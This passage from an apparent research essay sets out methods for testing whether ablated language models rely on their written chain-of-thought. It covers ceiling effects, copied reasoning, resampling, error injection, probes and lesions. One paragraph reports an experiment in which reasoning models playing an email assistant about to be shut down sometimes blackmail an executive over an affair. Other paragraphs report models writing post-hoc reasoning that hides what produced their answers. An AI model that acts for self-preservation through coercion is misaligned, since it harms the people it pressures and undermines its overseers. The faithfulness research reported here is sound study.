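Milder ceiling effects are easier to miss. One way to compare losses from different starting scores is to use odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Without reasoning, the ablation lowers the odds from 1.5 (60 per cent) to about 0.43 (30 per cent), dividing them by 3.5. If it also divides them by 3.5 when the model writes out its reasoning, they fall from 9 (90 per cent) to 2.57 (72 per cent). The loss is then 18 points instead of 30, so writing would seem to recover 12 points even though the damage was equally severe in terms of odds. In the invented example, that leaves 13 of the 25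 points to explain.

A better solution is to use harder questions for the written conditions, so that the intact model scores about 60 per cent there too. If the ablated model then scores 55 per cent with its own reasoning, a ceiling effect cannot explain why the drop is so small. But harder questions may call on other abilities, so using several levels of difficulty in every condition would be safer.

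Low scores cause the opposite problem. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that models counting in long texts without written reasoning got only 13 to 29 per cent right before any ablation. Their scores had little room to fall, so the damage could look mild. In the three-condition experiment, this would make writing seem less helpful to the ablated model than it is.

### Copied reasoning can give away the answer

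The copied reasoning separates the ability to use good steps from the ability to produce them. If the ablated model scored 88 per cent with copied reasoning but 40 per cent with its own, it could probably follow the steps but not write them. It would be more interesting if the model did better with its own reasoning than with the copy. This could happen if the intact model wrote "6 × 7 + 5" and left the product to be recalled, whereas the ablated model wrote out 6 × 7 as repeated addition.

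But a copied chain of thought often ends with the answer, which a model can simply repeat. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this with school word problems. When the steps were wrong but the last line gave the right answer, the small model Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95 per cent of the time. When the steps were right but the last line gave a wrong answer, it was right only 40 per cent of the time. Larger models did not always follow the wrong line less often, although one with 32 billion weights followed it in only 1 per cent of cases. An ablated model could therefore score 88 per cent with copied reasoning even if it could no longer do any arithmetic.

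Deleting the last line helps, but the calculation just before it may still contain the answer. The replacement text can also affect the model's answer. When Garcia replaced the line with a sentence about verifying the computation, a 7-billion-parameter model got the sign wrong in 94 of 100 answers.

Another option is to copy only the beginning of the chain of thought. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made a small edit 30 per cent of the way through a chain of thought, then had a different model continue it. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. A weak model solved 65.3 per cent of problems when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1 per cent when it continued a much stronger model's. The strong model solved 97.1 per cent even when it continued the weak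 model's reasoning. A good opening barely helped a model that could not do the rest, so a partial copy should help much less than a complete one.

The experimenter can also avoid relying on final answers by measuring the probability the ablated model assigns to each copied step. Nguyen and colleagues did something like this with pruned models. At points where the intact model had reconsidered its work, they compared the probability of the new paragraph it wrote next with the probability of repeating the previous paragraph. Over the first 32 tokens, the new paragraph's log-probability was higher by 15.3 in the intact model and by 5.0 after 70 per cent of the weights were removed. A similar comparison could show which steps of a calculation become unlikely after ablation.

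### Token limits

A token limit penalises a longer method even if the method works, just as a time limit does when testing a patient. Suppose a model needs 200 tokens of reasoning to recall a product and 600 to find it by adding. A model that has switched to adding would fail every question with a limit of 400 tokens, but would seem unharmed with a limit of 1,000.

This matters because damaged models often write more, as Jing and colleagues' pruned model did on easy problems. The experimenter should test several length limits and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. If accuracy rises with the limit, the model has a slow method that works. If accuracy stays flat, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues' pruned models, the model may be repeating itself without making progress.

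### Removing a step to see if it comes back

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on a written step by deleting the step and letting the model continue. But the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence and had the model continue from there many times. If a sentence with much the same meaning reappeared, they cut the text again at that point. They defined a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds it survived.

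Researchers tried this on four reasoning models playing an email assistant that is about to be shut down. The assistant learns that the executive responsible is having an affair, and some chains of thought end in blackmail. Sentences about the assistant's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and losing them hardly changed what the models did. Sentences that set out a plan came back more persistently, and losing them changed the models' behavior more. A sentence can therefore sound like the reason for an action but have little influence on it.

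The same method could be used on arithmetic. Suppose the ablated model writes "7 + 7 = 14" before answering 42. If it keeps writing such additions again after they are deleted, and is less accurate in the runs where it doesn't, it probably relies on them. If the intact model gets 42 without any additions, the two models are probably using different strategies. This blocking test targets a single step and leaves the model free to write everything else. However, the runs in which a step never returns are a selected group and may differ in other ways that affect the answer.

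Macar and colleagues also warn against inserting handwritten sentences. In the blackmail scenario, these had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model itself had produced at the same point. The difference was less clear in mathematics, where handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 64.7 per cent of cases and the model's own sentences changed it in 55.1 per cent.

### Inserting an error

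The experimenter can also make a step wrong instead of deleting it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, changed one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, point out the error and correct it, or bypass the error without mentioning it and still get the right answer. The table shows what Gemma-2-9B, a general language model, did.

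| Questions | Silently bypassed | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The distinction between bypassing and correcting an error is unreliable. Another language model sorted the unfollowed errors, and it classed anywhere from 4 to 89 per cent of them as silently bypassed, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. Whether the reasoning model followed the error can be judged much more reliably. Two people who checked 500 cases agreed on this every time.

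A model that bypasses an error in a written step must be able to reach the answer without that step. Gemma could nearly always do this on school problems. If an ablation destroyed that other route, the model should start to follow errors it used to bypass, which would suggest that it had come to depend on its written steps.

A model might also follow injected errors more often because the questions have become harder for it. When the injected errors were wrong numbers or operations, Gemma followed 3.9 per cent of them on school problems and 64.5 per cent on harder arithmetic with several steps. Any ablation that makes questions harder might raise the rate, whichever component it removes. The experimenter could compare the ablation with one elsewhere that lowers accuracy by the same amount, and check whether the wrong answers are the ones the false step implies. If the false step was "7 +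 7 = 15" and the model's final answer was 43, as that sum implies, the model was almost certainly using the sum.

A low rate is also ambiguous. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed only 2.7 to 16.8 per cent of errors across the three sets of questions, but it may still depend on its written steps and check them more carefully.

### Doubt and extra length

Von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning from nine reasoning models and edited it in a wider range of ways. For example, they inserted false statements, random characters or a passage from Wikipedia, or paraphrased everything the model had written so far. The models nearly always recovered. Sentences expressing doubt, such as "wait, that's not quite right", normally made up about 15 per cent of their reasoning. After most edits this share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

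Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed much of the doubt from the existing text, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8 per cent of sentences. They also made more mistakes than after other edits, and several wrote much less. Paraphrasing copied reasoning to hide the answer could therefore harm the model's performance independently of the ablation.

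The amount of extra text a model writes is a poor guide to what it had to repair. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 124 per cent more after a passage from Wikipedia, which it only had to ignore, but only 9 per cent more after a wrong step. So if an ablated model writes longer chains of thought full of "wait", something has disturbed it, but it may still be using its old method.

To test whether doubt helps, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit on a set of logic problems. When the edit had replaced an early step with reasoning about an unrelated topic, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems solved by 20.5 percentage points. After an early wrong step, the gain was only 0.9 points, perhaps because the models already recovered from most such errors. Like the restarts in the steering experiments, expressing doubt seems to help a model return to the question, which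 is different from finding another way to answer it.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

All these tests examine the text, but the model may have chosen its answer before writing any of it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for signs of this in five general language models. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason, then used a probe (a simple statistical classifier) to predict whether its final answer would be yes or no. They scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two answers.

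For Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.996 on questions about whether behaviour is socially acceptable. Written reasoning did not help the model on these questions, as its accuracy was 89.8 per cent without reasoning and 88.6 per cent with it. On logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, the probe scored only 0.878. The answer therefore seems to be available before the model writes out its reasoning mainly when the model doesn't need that reasoning.

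The researchers then added a signal that pushed the models towards the opposite answer, which often worked. In some of the resulting chains of thought, the model invented a fact, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it listed true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. In these cases the text did not reliably show what had produced the answer. However, the signal stayed on while the model wrote its answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself. In a separate test on a reasoning model, the researchers had some success in predicting answers but little in changing them.

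To check whether an ablated model had already recalled 42 when it began its sum, the experimenter could probe the intact and ablated models before and during the reasoning. If 42 is readable in the intact model from the start but in the ablated model only after the additions, the additions probably help the ablated model reach the answer.

Such probes can mislead when used during the reasoning, because the model may be about to mention a candidate answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate. They could identify that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time, but the model's eventual answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and probe, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the candidate. This objection applies less to Cox's probes, which were used before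 the reasoning began, when the answer was still many words away.

The last part of a chain of thought may also reveal little. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically switch from changing guesses to a stable answer well before they stop writing, often in a single step. Ending the reasoning there shortened it by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. An experimenter who deletes a step after that point and sees no change has therefore learned little about how the model found the answer.

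Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing activity inside the network. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the internal activity at the reasoning tokens with activity from a run without reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, this lowered the probability of the answer no more than replacing activity at random tokens did. The answer may not have depended on the reasoning, or the model may have already moved the useful information to other tokens in earlier layers. The main comparison used only 20 questions.

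### Lesions that no patient could have

The experimenter can choose exactly what to damage in a model, which makes the damage more selective than any stroke. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget the content of one reasoning step at a time, then asked for an answer without any reasoning. In Llama-3-8B, at least 95.7 per cent of answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same on average, and the score on a general knowledge test barely changed. But the researchers point out that when the answer to the original question does not change either, the model may have had more than one way to reach it.

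Combining lesions can help show whether the model has changed route. The experimenter can silence the components that recall products, those that add, or both. If silencing the adding components does little harm to multiplication in the intact model but ruins it in a model that has already lost recall, adding has become necessary. Studies of brain damage often lack the patients for this comparison. The experimenter would still have to check that the adding components are not needed for something more general, such as writing a coherent sentence.

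Researchers can also vary the size of a lesion. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports silencing attention heads in a reasoning model that has 1,920 of them. Silencing 128 or 256 made little difference to the model's accuracy in mathematics, whether researchers chose heads thought to matter for reasoning or other heads at random. With 512 silenced, accuracy was 28 per cent for the chosen heads and 37 per cent for the random ones. Researchers who stopped at 256 could have concluded that the chosen heads were unimportant.

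Repeating an experiment also guards against mistaking chance variation for an effect of the lesion. Silencing some heads in Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off slightly raised its score on a set of 30 competition problems. When Park and colleagues only reduced heads to half strength, the score fell from 30 to 20 per cent. It would be odd if the milder lesion did more harm, and with so few problems, chance is a likely explanation. An experimenter can run the same lesion hundreds of times on new questions, and can repeat Dura and colleagues' random control with many different sets of heads.

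A lesion in a model is also easy to reverse. Electrical stimulation gave patient SV a reversible lesion, but for at most ten seconds at a time. In a model, the experimenter could disable recall while the model writes and restore it for the answer, or do the reverse. If the ablated model can answer only once recall is restored, the text it added was not enough to produce the answer without recall.

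The experimenter could also give the intact model a half-finished chain of thought from the ablated one. Macar and colleagues did this with reasoning that a hint had biased towards a wrong answer. They gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first few sentences of the biased reasoning. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If the intact model carried on adding after the ablated model's first few lines, those lines would be enough to sustain the new method without the damage.

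Finally, the experimenter can compare the damaged model with the undamaged one. A patient who adds up sevens after a stroke may have always done so, and often nobody can check. But the experimenter can ask the intact model the same question a thousand times and count how often it adds.
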